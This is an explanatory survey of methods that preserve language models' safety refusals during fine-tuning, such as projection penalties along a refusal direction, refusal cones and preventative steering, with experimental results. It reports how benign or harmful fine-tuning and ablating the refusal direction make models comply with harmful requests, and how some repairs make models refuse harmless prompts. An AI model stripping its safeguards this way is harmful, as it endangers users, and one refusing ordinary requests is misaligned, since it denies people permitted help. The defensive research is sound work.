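# Constraining fine-tuning along refusal and alignment directions to preserve safety

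## How fine-tuning weakens refusal and what can be held fixed

Fine-tuning a language model on new data can weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests, which developers instil through safety training. Constraining fine-tuning along refusal and alignment directions is a family of techniques for preserving that tendency. Researchers look for a small number of directions, in either the vectors the model computes or its weights, that seem responsible for refusal, and then limit how far fine-tuning can move the model with respect to them.

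### Safety training, refusal and fine-tuning

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, which includes text about weapons, fraud and other subjects its developers don't want it to explain to users. Developers then show the model harmful prompts paired with refusals (such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that"), or reward it for answers that human raters prefer, until it refuses such prompts and is considered aligned. This safety training does not delete what the model learned before. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes safety training as a routing problem, in which the model already represents harmful content internally and the training connects those representations to a refusal instead of an answer.

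Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, usually pairs of a prompt and the answer the customer wants. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes the goal as a model that more reliably produces a desired style and content. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to make the wanted answers more probable. The procedure doesn't protect refusal because it doesn't take refusal into account.

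Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Most experiments in this field instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses fewer computing resources. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices for each weight matrix it adapts. If W is a frozen 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 16 trains a 4,096 × 16 matrix B and a 16 × 4,096 matrix A, and the model computes with W + BA. This requires training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The rank limits how many independent directions the update can have but not which ones, so LoRA alone is not a safety constraint, although it often does less damage than full fine-tuning.

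### Two ways to lose refusal

Fine-tuning on harmless data can be enough to weaken refusal. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples raised the share of harmful test prompts that the model answered unsafely from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the share was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

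The LoRA run is probably the better evidence that benign fine-tuning weakens refusal in particular. After training on 5,000 examples, the LoRA model still scored 65.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Full fine-tuning cut the score from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it damaged much more than refusal.

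The size of the effect varies a lot with the data. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, used LoRA to fine-tune a safety-trained Llama 2 7B on sentences labelled by sentiment, and the model then gave unsafe answers to only 1.3% of harmful prompts. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, also used LoRA on a Llama 2 7B model, but with about 16,700 examples of reasoning problems and general dialogue, and the success rate of their attack prompts rose from 6.1% to 61.2%. They argue that the simple classification sets common in earlier work make defences look better than they are. The choice of examples within a dataset also matters. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, had a judge model rate harmfulness from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on all of Dolly, another harmless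 instruction set, raised the rating from 1.18 to 1.61, while 100 random Dolly examples raised it only to 1.21. The 100 examples with the strongest effect on the weights, after a correction for answer length, raised it to 3.71.

Fine-tuning on openly harmful examples gives much less variable results. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on 100 harmful prompts with compliant answers. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused 92% to 96% of a set of harmful test prompts. Afterward it refused none in any of three runs. Five other aligned models, from four model families in all, refused 6% or less after training.

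### Hidden states and the refusal direction

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a series of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). Each layer updates the vector by adding the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward network. The vector at a given layer is called the token's hidden state at that layer. The model converts the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

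Hidden states are points in a space, and one can ask whether harmful and harmless prompts land in different parts of it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the hidden states at the few template tokens that follow the user's instruction, where the model has read the whole request and has not yet written anything. At each layer and each of these positions they averaged the states for the harmful prompts, averaged those for the harmless prompts, and subtracted:

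$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The refusal direction r is the mean hidden state for harmful prompts minus the mean for harmless ones. Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, but this example uses two. Suppose two harmful prompts have the hidden states (4, 7) and (6, 5), and two harmless ones have (1, 3) and (3, 1). The harmful mean is (5, 6) and the harmless mean is (2, 2), so r is (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction.

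Projection measures how much of a hidden state lies along that direction. The harmful prompt at (4, 7) has a projection of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8, while the harmless prompt at (1, 3) has a projection of only 3. For the harmful prompt, the part of the state along the refusal direction is 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 6.4), and the remainder is (−0.8, 0.6). In general, for a unit vector r̂ and a hidden state x, the part along r̂ is r̂(r̂ᵀx) and the remainder is x − r̂(r̂ᵀx). The same arithmetic works with several directions at once, and on weight updates as well as hidden states.

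A difference of means picks up anything that differs between the two sets of prompts, including topic and wording, so the subtraction alone proves nothing about refusal. Arditi and colleagues therefore tested the effects of removing and adding the direction in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. To remove it, they replaced every hidden state, at all layers and all tokens, with its outside part, which turns (4, 7) into (−0.8, 0.6) in the example. The models then complied with harmful instructions that they had almost always refused. To induce refusal, they added r to the hidden states at a single layer, which in the example moves the harmless prompt at (1, 3) to (4, 7), the position of one of the harmful prompts. This made the models refuse harmless instructions. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

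Arditi and colleagues found this direction by search. Every layer and token position supplies a candidate vector, and they kept the one that did best at these two jobs on a separate validation set with little other change in behaviour. They then tested it on prompts outside both sets, so the result is not circular. Removing the direction worked much better on some models than on others. When they built the removal permanently into the weights, Qwen 7B carried out 79.2% of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark, up from 7.0%. Llama 2 7B carried out 22.6% with its default system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, and 79.9% without it. Llama 2 70B carried out 4.4% with the prompt.

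Later work supports the basic finding. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that directions extracted in the same way raise refusal in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, while random vectors do not. It also splits refusal into a common direction and parts specific to each type of refusal, so one vector may not fully capture it.

### What a defender can hold fixed

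If fine-tuning moves the hidden state of the harmful prompt from (4, 7) to (1, 3), the state travels a distance of 5 directly backwards along the refusal direction. Its projection onto that direction drops from 8 to 3, the value of a harmless prompt. If the state moves to (8, 4) instead, the distance is again 5, but the projection stays at 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 8.

A defender who limits movement along the refusal direction would block the move to (1, 3) and allow the move to (8, 4). Du and colleagues take this approach, computing one refusal direction for every layer and penalising changes in the projection onto it. Another option is to limit embedding drift, the total distance that hidden states on safety prompts travel, which treats the two moves as equally bad. Limiting drift is safer if refusal depends on directions nobody has found. It may also leave less room for learning the task, since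 a task may need hidden states to move for reasons unrelated to refusal.

Defenders can also limit changes to the weights, which produce the hidden states. When fine-tuning adds an update ΔW to a weight matrix, the matrix's output for an input vector x changes by ΔWx. A restriction on ΔW therefore applies to every prompt, including those the defender never thought to test, whereas a penalty on hidden states acts directly only on the text used to compute it. However, the size of an update is a poor guide to its effect. A small ΔW can undo refusal if it lines up with the inputs that harmful prompts produce, while a large one that misses those inputs may leave refusal intact. So the defender needs a way to identify which weight changes matter. One candidate is the alignment direction, the difference between the weights of an aligned model and those of its unaligned counterpart.

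A defender can also constrain the model's outputs on harmful prompts instead of its internals. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes a provider that prepares a set of trusted safety prompts and a shared refusal text before any customer data arrives, then trains the model towards that refusal alongside the customer's task. This method targets refusal behaviour directly, so it needs no theory of where the model represents refusal. It cannot guarantee that the model will refuse harmful requests unlike those in the set.

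### The situations in which defences face a test

In the mildest case, the customer has no bad intent and the dataset has no harmful examples, so the defence only has to prevent the side effects of learning the task.

Accidental contamination occurs when a few harmful examples slip into an otherwise ordinary dataset. Experimenters imitate this by mixing harmful examples into task data in proportion p, and Huang and colleagues assume that the provider cannot separate the harmful examples from the rest. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) adds that a provider who defends the model in advance does not know p and never sees the data.

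Refusal is hardest to preserve when the fine-tuner is deliberately trying to remove it, because they choose both the harmful examples and their share of the data. *Antibody* (2026) treats intentional and unintentional contamination under one threat model, and intent makes no difference to training once the dataset is fixed. Lee and colleagues separate the two with good reason, since a defence that holds at 5% harmful data protects a careless customer, but someone who wants to remove refusal will use more. Screening uploads helps only to a degree. Guan and colleagues note that off-the-shelf moderation tools easily catch openly harmful pairs, but their own outlier examples contain nothing these tools would flag.

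All of this assumes that the defender has some control over the training, as a provider that hosts fine-tuning usually does. The customer uploads a dataset and starts a job, the provider runs the optimisation, and the finished model stays on the provider's servers. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* assumes that the attacker can supply a fully harmful dataset but the provider controls every parameter update. The provider can act before the upload by hardening the aligned model, during training by adding a penalty or filtering updates, or afterwards by repairing the weights. Huang and colleagues note that hardening requires extra computation only once, while the other two require it for every fine-tuning request.

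Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* documents hosted jobs of this kind for Gemini models, but OpenAI is closing its own fine-tuning platform. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining active customers cannot create new jobs from January 6, 2027. Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation* describes a service in which the customer writes the training loop and the loss function (the quantity that training minimises), and the company supplies the machines. A provider of that sort could still inspect or repair the weights, but it could not rely on a safety penalty inside a loss that the customer writes. Someone who downloads open weights can train them without any constraint.

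### How researchers score the result

The harmful score is the percentage of a model's answers to harmful prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe. Huang and colleagues compute it on 1,000 prompts held out from training. Task accuracy is the model's score on the task it was fine-tuned for, such as the share of test sentences whose sentiment it labels correctly. A defence has to do well on both, because a provider could keep the harmful score low by not fine-tuning the model.

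Their results for plain fine-tuning, with no safety constraint, show why task accuracy alone is no warning. Each run used 1,000 examples of the sentiment task with a growing harmful share:

| Harmful share of the data | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 81.5% |
| 5% | 21.9% | 91.7% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 93.1% |
| 15% | 49.3% | 92.7% |
| 20% | 61.7% | 92.9% |

A customer who checked only the sentiment labels would have no reason to complain about the model in the last row.

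Attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers instead of refusing, but each paper defines answering differently. Du and colleagues search the response for a list of harmless stock phrases and count the attack as successful if they find none. Guo and colleagues ask a judge model whether the response is unsafe. Figures from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even for the same model. Huang and colleagues also use the abbreviation HS for attack success rate, while Du and colleagues use it for an average rating between 1 and 5.

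Results depend on the rule used to score answers. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 answers to harmful prompts both by refusal phrases and by Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and the two methods disagreed on more than a tenth of them. In 92% of the disagreements, the classifier rated the answer safe although it contained no recognisable refusal. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) likewise reports that phrase matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that depends on the model's style. Counting refusals can also miss harm. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, after fine-tuning on Dolly, still refused most of the test prompts, but the answers it did give included threats and sexual insults, which the original model had not produced.

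None of these measures penalises a model that refuses everything. Careful studies therefore also count refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. One of the repairs that Lee and colleagues tried restored refusal of harmful prompts to 98%, but the repaired model also refused 66% of the harmless ones.

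## Penalising movement along the refusal direction

ProCon (for "projection constraint"), a method from Du and colleagues, adds a term to the training loss that penalises changes in projection. A later method, RefusalGuard, protects several directions at once and leaves the model's own weights frozen.

### How ProCon computes the penalty

ProCon requires a reference measurement before training starts. Du and colleagues compute each layer's refusal direction from hidden states at the last token of each prompt and scale it to length 1. They then run the aligned model on the training examples and record, at every layer, the projection of each answer token's hidden state onto that layer's refusal direction.

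During fine-tuning, the same tokens produce new hidden states as the weights change. If r is the refusal direction at some layer, x₀ is a token's original hidden state there and x is its current one, the penalty for that token and layer is

$$\left| r^{\top}x - r^{\top}x_0 \right|$$

ProCon sums the penalties over all layers and answer tokens, averages over training examples, and adds the result to the task loss with a weight α:

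$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{ProCon}}$$

Suppose the direction is again (0.6, 0.8), the model has a single layer, and the training answer has two tokens. The first token's hidden state moves from (1, 3), where its projection is 3, to (5, 0), where its projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. This move covers a distance of 5 but adds nothing to the penalty, because the projection is unchanged. The second token's state moves only about 2.2, from (3, 1) to (1, 0), but its projection falls from 2.6 to 0.6, which adds 2.0 to the penalty. If the task loss on this example is 1.5, the total loss is 1.7 when α is 0.1 and 5.5 when α is 2. In the second case, the weighted penalty of 4 is larger than the task loss.

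The penalty is the same for movement either way along the refusal direction, so on its own it does not train the model to refuse more than it did before.

### Early drift and the warm-up stage

Du and colleagues designed ProCon after tracking the refusal direction during plain fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They recomputed the direction at intervals and compared it with the original by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The direction rotated in all three models, fastest during the first of ten passes through the data. They call this rotation "drift", but it is different from embedding drift. In the two Llama models the rotation grew with depth, while in Qwen2 it was greatest in the middle layers.

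Their explanation is that the training loss is high at the start, which produces large weight updates.

A constant penalty trades safety against task performance. With α at 0.1 or 0.2, the models kept their gains on the task but recovered only part of their safety. With α at 1 or 2, they became safer but learned the task less well. Because so much of the rotation happens early, Du and colleagues tried applying a strong penalty (α at 1 or 2) only during a warm-up stage, then removing it for ordinary fine-tuning.

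The warm-up makes training longer, because models improve little at the task during it and still need the usual ten passes afterwards. About four warm-up passes were enough for the Llama models, but Qwen2 needed about 16, for a total of 26 passes instead of ten. Du and colleagues guess that Qwen2 had received less safety training beforehand, but they had no way to check. To test whether longer training alone could explain the benefit, they extended plain fine-tuning to the same total length. Safety got worse and task accuracy didn't improve.

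It is a little surprising that a penalty can keep protecting refusal after being removed. If this happens because early updates are large, the warm-up must lower the training loss even though it hardly raises task accuracy. That could happen if the model learns the style and format of the answers first. Keeping a very light penalty (α of 0.001 or 0.01) after the warm-up made no consistent difference. It lowered attack success on Llama 2 from 20.5% to about 17%, but on Llama 3 the rate of 37.9% rose to 40.6% with α at 0.001 and fell to 35.1% with α at 0.01.

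### Why ProCon adds safety examples

Ordinary training data contains harmless requests, whose hidden states lie towards one end of the refusal direction. A penalty computed only on these examples does not directly constrain the hidden states that harmful prompts produce. Du and colleagues therefore mixed 1,000 safety-oriented examples into the training data so that the penalty would also apply at the other end.

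They support this choice with an argument from Fisher information, a measure of how tightly data pin down a quantity. In their expression, the information along the refusal direction is an average over training examples of

$$\kappa(z)\,\left(r^{\top}\nabla_\theta m_\theta(s)\right)^2$$

Here m is the hidden state for example s, the gradient describes how m responds to changes in the weights θ, and κ(z) describes how sensitive the activation function is at projection z. If every example sits on one side, κ may be small throughout and the constraint weak. The argument is more a motivation than a derivation, but in practice the models typically needed half as many warm-up passes when the data included safety examples.

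Safety examples also teach refusal directly, and many developers use them as a defence without any penalty. Any result for the penalty combined with safety examples therefore has to be compared with the result for safety examples alone.

### Tests on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2

Du and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA on their mix of reasoning problems and general dialogue, and measured task accuracy on 500 held-out reasoning problems. They averaged attack success over six sets of prompts, two of plain harmful requests and four of jailbreaks, which reword or wrap a request to get past refusal. Each cell below gives attack success, then task accuracy.

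| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 6.1% / 41.6% | 5.7% / 73.6% | 18.9% / 63.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 61.2% / 66.0% | 71.3% / 76.6% | 69.1% / 75.0% |
| Constant penalty | 28.8% / 66.2% | 62.7% / 76.4% | 36.3% / 74.8% |
| Warm-up penalty | 20.5% / 66.4% | 37.9% / 77.0% | 33.5% / 75.6% |
| Constant penalty and safety examples | 17.0% / 66.8% | 12.5% / 76.8% | 21.2% / 75.8% |
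| Warm-up penalty and safety examples | 12.9% / 67.0% | 9.2% / 76.2% | 17.6% / 76.0% |

None of the ProCon variants reduced task accuracy by an amount this test could detect. With 500 questions, sampling error is about two percentage points, so the small differences within each column are not meaningful. However, Llama 3 is a weak test of whether the penalty obstructs learning, because plain fine-tuning raised its accuracy by only 3 points, compared with 24 for Llama 2.

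The constant penalty more than halved attack success on Llama 2 but barely helped on Llama 3, where two of the four jailbreak types worked at least as often as after plain fine-tuning. On all three models, constraining every layer worked better than constraining only the last one.

The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of attack. With the warm-up penalty and safety examples, Llama 2 complied with fewer than 3% of plain harmful requests. It complied with 48% of the prompts from PAIR, an automated attack that tailors a jailbreak to each request, compared with 32% for the aligned model before fine-tuning.

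### How much of the gain comes from the penalty

Du and colleagues reported results for safety examples without a penalty only on Llama 2. They tested three training sets. One added 100 harmful prompts with compliant answers to the usual mix, and another was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. The table gives attack success.

| Training data | Plain | Safety examples alone | Warm-up penalty alone | Both |
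|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and dialogue | 61.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| The same, with 100 harmful examples | 67.1% | 46.4% | 39.8% | 15.2% |
| GSM8K | 51.4% | 40.6% | not reported | 9.5% |

On this model, the penalty clearly adds protection beyond what the safety examples provide. Adding it to the safety examples lowered attack success by a further 22 to 31 percentage points, and on the first two training sets the penalty alone lowered it more than the safety examples alone did. The constant penalty was much weaker against the 100 harmful examples, where it reduced attack success only to 56.0%. Task accuracy on that training set stayed between 65% and 67% in all these runs.

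The harmful examples made up about 0.6% of the data, so this run is closer to accidental contamination than to a determined attempt to remove refusal.

The penalty's contribution is much less clear for Llama 3. With the constant penalty alone, attack success was 62.7%, and adding safety examples reduced it to 12.5%. The safety examples might have achieved nearly all of that reduction without the penalty, and no run rules this out. The same is true of Qwen2, although there the penalty had a large effect by itself.

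A closely related method gives better evidence that a penalty can work without safety examples. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 reasoning examples that included no harmful content and no safety examples. They penalised the squared change in projection onto a direction that, unlike ProCon's, separates refusals of harmful prompts from compliant answers to the same prompts. On the 7B model, plain fine-tuning raised the share of harmful prompts that the model fulfilled from 13.3% to 25.3%, and the penalty reduced it to 11.3%. On the 3B model, the share rose from 10.0% to 20.3% and returned to 10.0% with the penalty. With the penalty, accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions was 3 to 4 points lower than after plain fine-tuning. However, the damage to safety was far milder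 than in the ProCon experiments. They also didn't apply the penalty to the other models they tried, because those models didn't become less safe in the way the method is meant to repair.

Du and colleagues did not measure how often their models refuse harmless requests, which matters because training on safety examples can make a model refuse more of them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on three tasks in turn and mixed 350 refusals and 150 helpful answers into the data for each. Attack success fell from 52.1% in the aligned model to 1.0%, but refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used no projection penalty, and safety examples made up about 9% of their data, compared with about 6% in the ProCon runs. Despite these differences, some of ProCon's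 low attack success could come from the model refusing more requests in general, including harmless ones.

### Refusal cones

ProCon protects one direction per layer, but refusal may depend on more than one. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several further directions that control refusal but barely affect one another, so that removing one from the hidden states leaves the projection onto another almost unchanged. Their effect on refusal weakened as their number grew. A model could in principle stay unchanged along one of these directions and still lose refusal through changes along the others.

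A refusal cone is a way to describe several directions together. If b₁ to b_k are unit vectors at right angles to one another, the cone contains every combination of them with weights of zero or more:

$$C = \{\alpha_1 b_1 + \dots + \alpha_k b_k : \alpha_j \ge 0\}$$

The refusal subspace is the larger set that also allows negative weights. Researchers find the vectors by optimisation instead of subtracting one mean from another. According to *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), the search minimises two losses at once. The ablation loss is low if the model answers harmful prompts after the search removes the vectors from its hidden states, and the addition loss is low if the model refuses harmless prompts when the search adds directions from the set. Both losses are based on the tests that Arditi and colleagues used to choose a single direction.

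Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, use refusal cones to track what fine-tuning does to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They compute four main quantities:

- **Alignment** is the cosine similarity between a harmful prompt's hidden state and its projection into the refusal subspace. It equals the length of the projection divided by the length of the whole state.
- **Projected magnitude** is the length of that projection, which they report relative to the aligned model.
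- **Cone drift** compares the original subspace with one recomputed after fine-tuning. It is 0 if the two coincide and 1 if they are at right angles. With a single direction, it is 1 minus the absolute cosine similarity that Du and colleagues use.
- **Interference** is the share of the task's push on a harmful prompt's hidden state that falls inside the refusal subspace.

For cone drift, the formula is

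$$1 - \frac{1}{k}\left\|B_0^{\top}B_t\right\|_*$$

where the columns of B₀ and B_t are the original and recomputed vectors. The norm adds up the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces.

| Measure | Aligned model | After fine-tuning without a penalty | After fine-tuning with RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Projected magnitude | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Cone drift | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
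| Interference | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Attack success | 7% | 41% | 12% |

Fine-tuning also unbalanced the cone. In the aligned model, harmful prompts activated four directions about equally, each accounting for 24% to 26% of the total. After fine-tuning without a penalty, one direction accounted for 46% and the weakest for 14%. Asif and Amiri argue that this makes refusal more brittle because it depends mostly on one direction.

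All of these measures worsened steadily as attack success rose. The association is strong, but quantities that change during the same training run tend to correlate whatever the cause. The starting value for alignment is also puzzling. If the projection has 0.91 of the length of the whole state, about 83% of the squared length lies in the refusal subspace, which is remarkably high for a handful of directions out of 4,096.

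### How RefusalGuard constrains edits

RefusalGuard doesn't train the model's weights, even through LoRA. It builds on representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which freezes the model and learns small edits to its hidden states at chosen layers and token positions. An edit changes the state h to

$$\tilde{h} = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The matrix R extracts a few coordinates of the hidden state h, Wh + b gives their new values, and Rᵀ maps the difference between the new and old values back into the hidden state. Training adjusts only R, W and b.

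Asif and Amiri add a penalty on the part of each edit that lies inside the refusal subspace. They project the edit h̃ − h onto the subspace, square the length of the result, average over the edited tokens and sum over layers. A weight λ sets the penalty's strength relative to the task loss. Suppose hidden states have three coordinates and the refusal subspace consists of the first two. For an edit of (0.3, 0.4, 5), the part inside the subspace has length 0.5, so the penalty is 0.25. The change of 5 in the third coordinate adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty uses the whole subspace, so the cone's restriction to positive weights does not affect it.

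The main test uses deliberately harsh training data, consisting of only ten harmful examples. Asif and Amiri also fine-tuned on three harmless datasets: GSM8K, the medical questions of MedQA, and OpenOrca, a set of general instructions. The table shows attack success against Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench, a collection of plain harmful requests. It also shows accuracy on the dataset used for fine-tuning, except in the first row, which shows accuracy on GSM8K.

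| Fine-tuning data | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 70.5% | 0.9% | 76.0% | 67.0% |
| GSM8K | 36.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| MedQA | 35.0% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| OpenOrca | 37.0% | 4.8% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

Results after ten harmful examples were similar on four other models from the Gemma and Qwen families. Across all five models and three sets of harmful prompts, attack success was between 68% and 79% with LoRA and below 7% with RefusalGuard.

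On harmless data, the method lowers Llama's accuracy by about two points, which many providers would probably accept. The nine-point gap after harmful fine-tuning is harder to interpret. Neither model was trained on maths in that experiment, so slower learning can't explain the gap. RefusalGuard's edits may have damaged an ability the model already had, but the size of any damage is unknown because the results do not include the aligned model's own score.

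The attack success of 0.9% also fits poorly with another result from the same test. A judge rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and 21% of the RefusalGuard model's answers to AdvBench prompts received the highest or nearly the highest rating. The average rating was 1.85, almost exactly what would result if 21% of answers scored 5 and the rest scored 1. It is difficult to see how a model that refuses 99% of the prompts could give seriously harmful answers to a fifth of them. With LoRA, the corresponding share was 67%, close to its attack success of 70.5%. RefusalGuard is much safer than LoRA on either measure, but the ratings suggest a less complete recovery than the attack success rate does.

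### Whether frozen weights explain the result

LoRA and RefusalGuard differ in two ways, since RefusalGuard replaces weight updates with edits and also penalises those edits. The natural control is ReFT with no penalty. Asif and Amiri left it out of their main comparison but did test it on Llama 3.1 8B while varying λ:

| Penalty weight λ | Attack success | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 78.1% |
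| 0.01 | 27% | 77.9% |
| 0.05 | 17% | 77.6% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 77.2% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 76.4% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 74.9% |

Attack success still reached 41% without the penalty, so freezing the weights is not enough. It fell steadily as λ rose, which is good evidence that the penalty itself helps, and the penalty reduces accuracy only slightly up to a λ of about 0.1. But even the strongest penalty left attack success at 7%, well above the 0.9% in the main test, so the two experiments must differ in some other respect. We cannot tell how much of the drop from 70.5% to 0.9% comes from the penalty and how much from replacing LoRA with edits.

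### What the penalties leave free

ProCon's penalty can be zero even when the refusal direction rotates. In the earlier example, the mean hidden state was (5, 6) for harmful prompts and (2, 2) for harmless ones, so the direction was (3, 4). Suppose fine-tuning shifts all the harmful states by (4, −3), at right angles to that direction. No projection changes, so the penalty is zero, but the recomputed direction is (9, 3) − (2, 2) = (7, 1), and its cosine similarity with the original is only 0.71. In practice, Du and colleagues found that ProCon kept the recomputed direction closer to the original in all three models, especially in deeper layers.

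A more serious gap is that ProCon measures projections only on training examples. The constraint carries over to harmful prompts only to the extent that they produce inputs similar to combinations of the training inputs. For a single weight matrix, an update ΔW changes the projection by rᵀΔWx, which depends on the input x. If rᵀΔW is (0, 1), the projection doesn't change for training inputs of (1, 0) and (2, 0), but it shifts by 3 for a harmful prompt with the input (1, 3). Zhu and colleagues, whose penalty has the same limitation, therefore go too far in arguing that the constraint carries over to every prompt because LoRA applies the same ΔW to all of them. Their results on harmful prompts outside the training data suggest that the inputs can be similar enough, though the large benefit of safety examples on Llama 3 suggests that they sometimes aren't.

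RefusalGuard misses a different kind of movement, which an edit causes in later layers, because it penalises only what each edit adds at its own layer. An edit at layer 8 could lie entirely outside the refusal subspace there, pass through the frozen layers above, and change the refusal part of the hidden state at layer 16. The penalty at layer 16 would not count that change, because the edit at layer 16 didn't make it. ProCon compares each hidden state with the aligned model's, so it would count the change if it occurred on a training example.

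The choice of layers matters too. When Zhu and colleagues penalised seven layers of the 3B model, movement along their direction almost vanished in those layers but continued in later ones. The model still fulfilled 18.7% of harmful prompts, and this share returned to 10.0% only when they extended the penalty to 14 layers. On the 7B model, however, extending it from five layers to nine raised the share from 11.3% to 19.3%.

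ProCon and RefusalGuard both take their directions from the aligned model and never update them. This keeps the reference from drifting as fine-tuning weakens safety, but it assumes that the refusal direction stays where it was. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can change the layer and token position at which the refusal direction appears. Distance from the original direction can also be a poor guide to safety. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments on Mistral, the direction recomputed after plain fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the original, and attack success was 69.6%. Fine-tuning with safety examples gave a similar cosine similarity, 0.72, but attack success was only 1.0%.

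## Adding or removing a direction while the model trains

ProCon and RefusalGuard penalise a shift that the training data produces. Preventative steering and concept ablation fine-tuning instead change the hidden states during training, so that training pushes the weights less towards that shift. Preventative steering adds the direction of an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy, while concept ablation removes it. Both changes stop when training ends.

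### How preventative steering works

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in a model's hidden states that represents a character trait. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compute one. A model answers questions under a system prompt that asks for the trait and under another that asks for its opposite, and a judge model discards answers that don't fit. The vector is the mean hidden state over the first set of answers minus the mean over the second. The refusal direction is also a difference of means, but it uses hidden states from prompts instead of answers.

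During fine-tuning, preventative steering adds the vector v to every token's hidden state h, at one layer or at all of them:

$$\tilde{h} = h + c\,v$$

The number c sets the strength of the added vector. Pushing a model towards evil during training can make the trained model less evil. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the added vector has already moved the model along the trait direction, so the model no longer has to move that way itself to fit the data.

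Suppose the hidden state's coordinate along the trait direction is 1 in the aligned model, and the training answers are most probable when it is 4. Training changes the weights until the coordinate, including whatever steering adds, reaches 4.

| Added during training | Total at the start | Shift the weights learn | Coordinate once steering stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | +1 | 2 |
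| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | −2 | −1 |
| −2 | −1 | +5 | 6 |

With 5 added, the total starts too high, so the weights learn to move away from the trait and the finished model has less of it than the aligned model did. The last row shows that steering away from the trait during training can backfire because the weights then have to learn a larger shift toward it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cites a test by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from a harmful persona raised the share of misaligned answers from 24% to 51%, but the test had only one run per condition.

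Grant and colleagues checked this account by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with LoRA on malicious advice. At the start of plain fine-tuning, the training signal pushed hidden states towards the evil vector. When they added the vector at a strength of 2, the signal pushed hidden states away from it, as in the row with 5 added. After training, the steered model's hidden states also projected less onto the evil vector than the original model's did. But the steered model still learned some of the trait. A judge rated its answers 33.3 out of 100 for evil on average, compared with 91.7 after plain fine-tuning and roughly zero for the original model.

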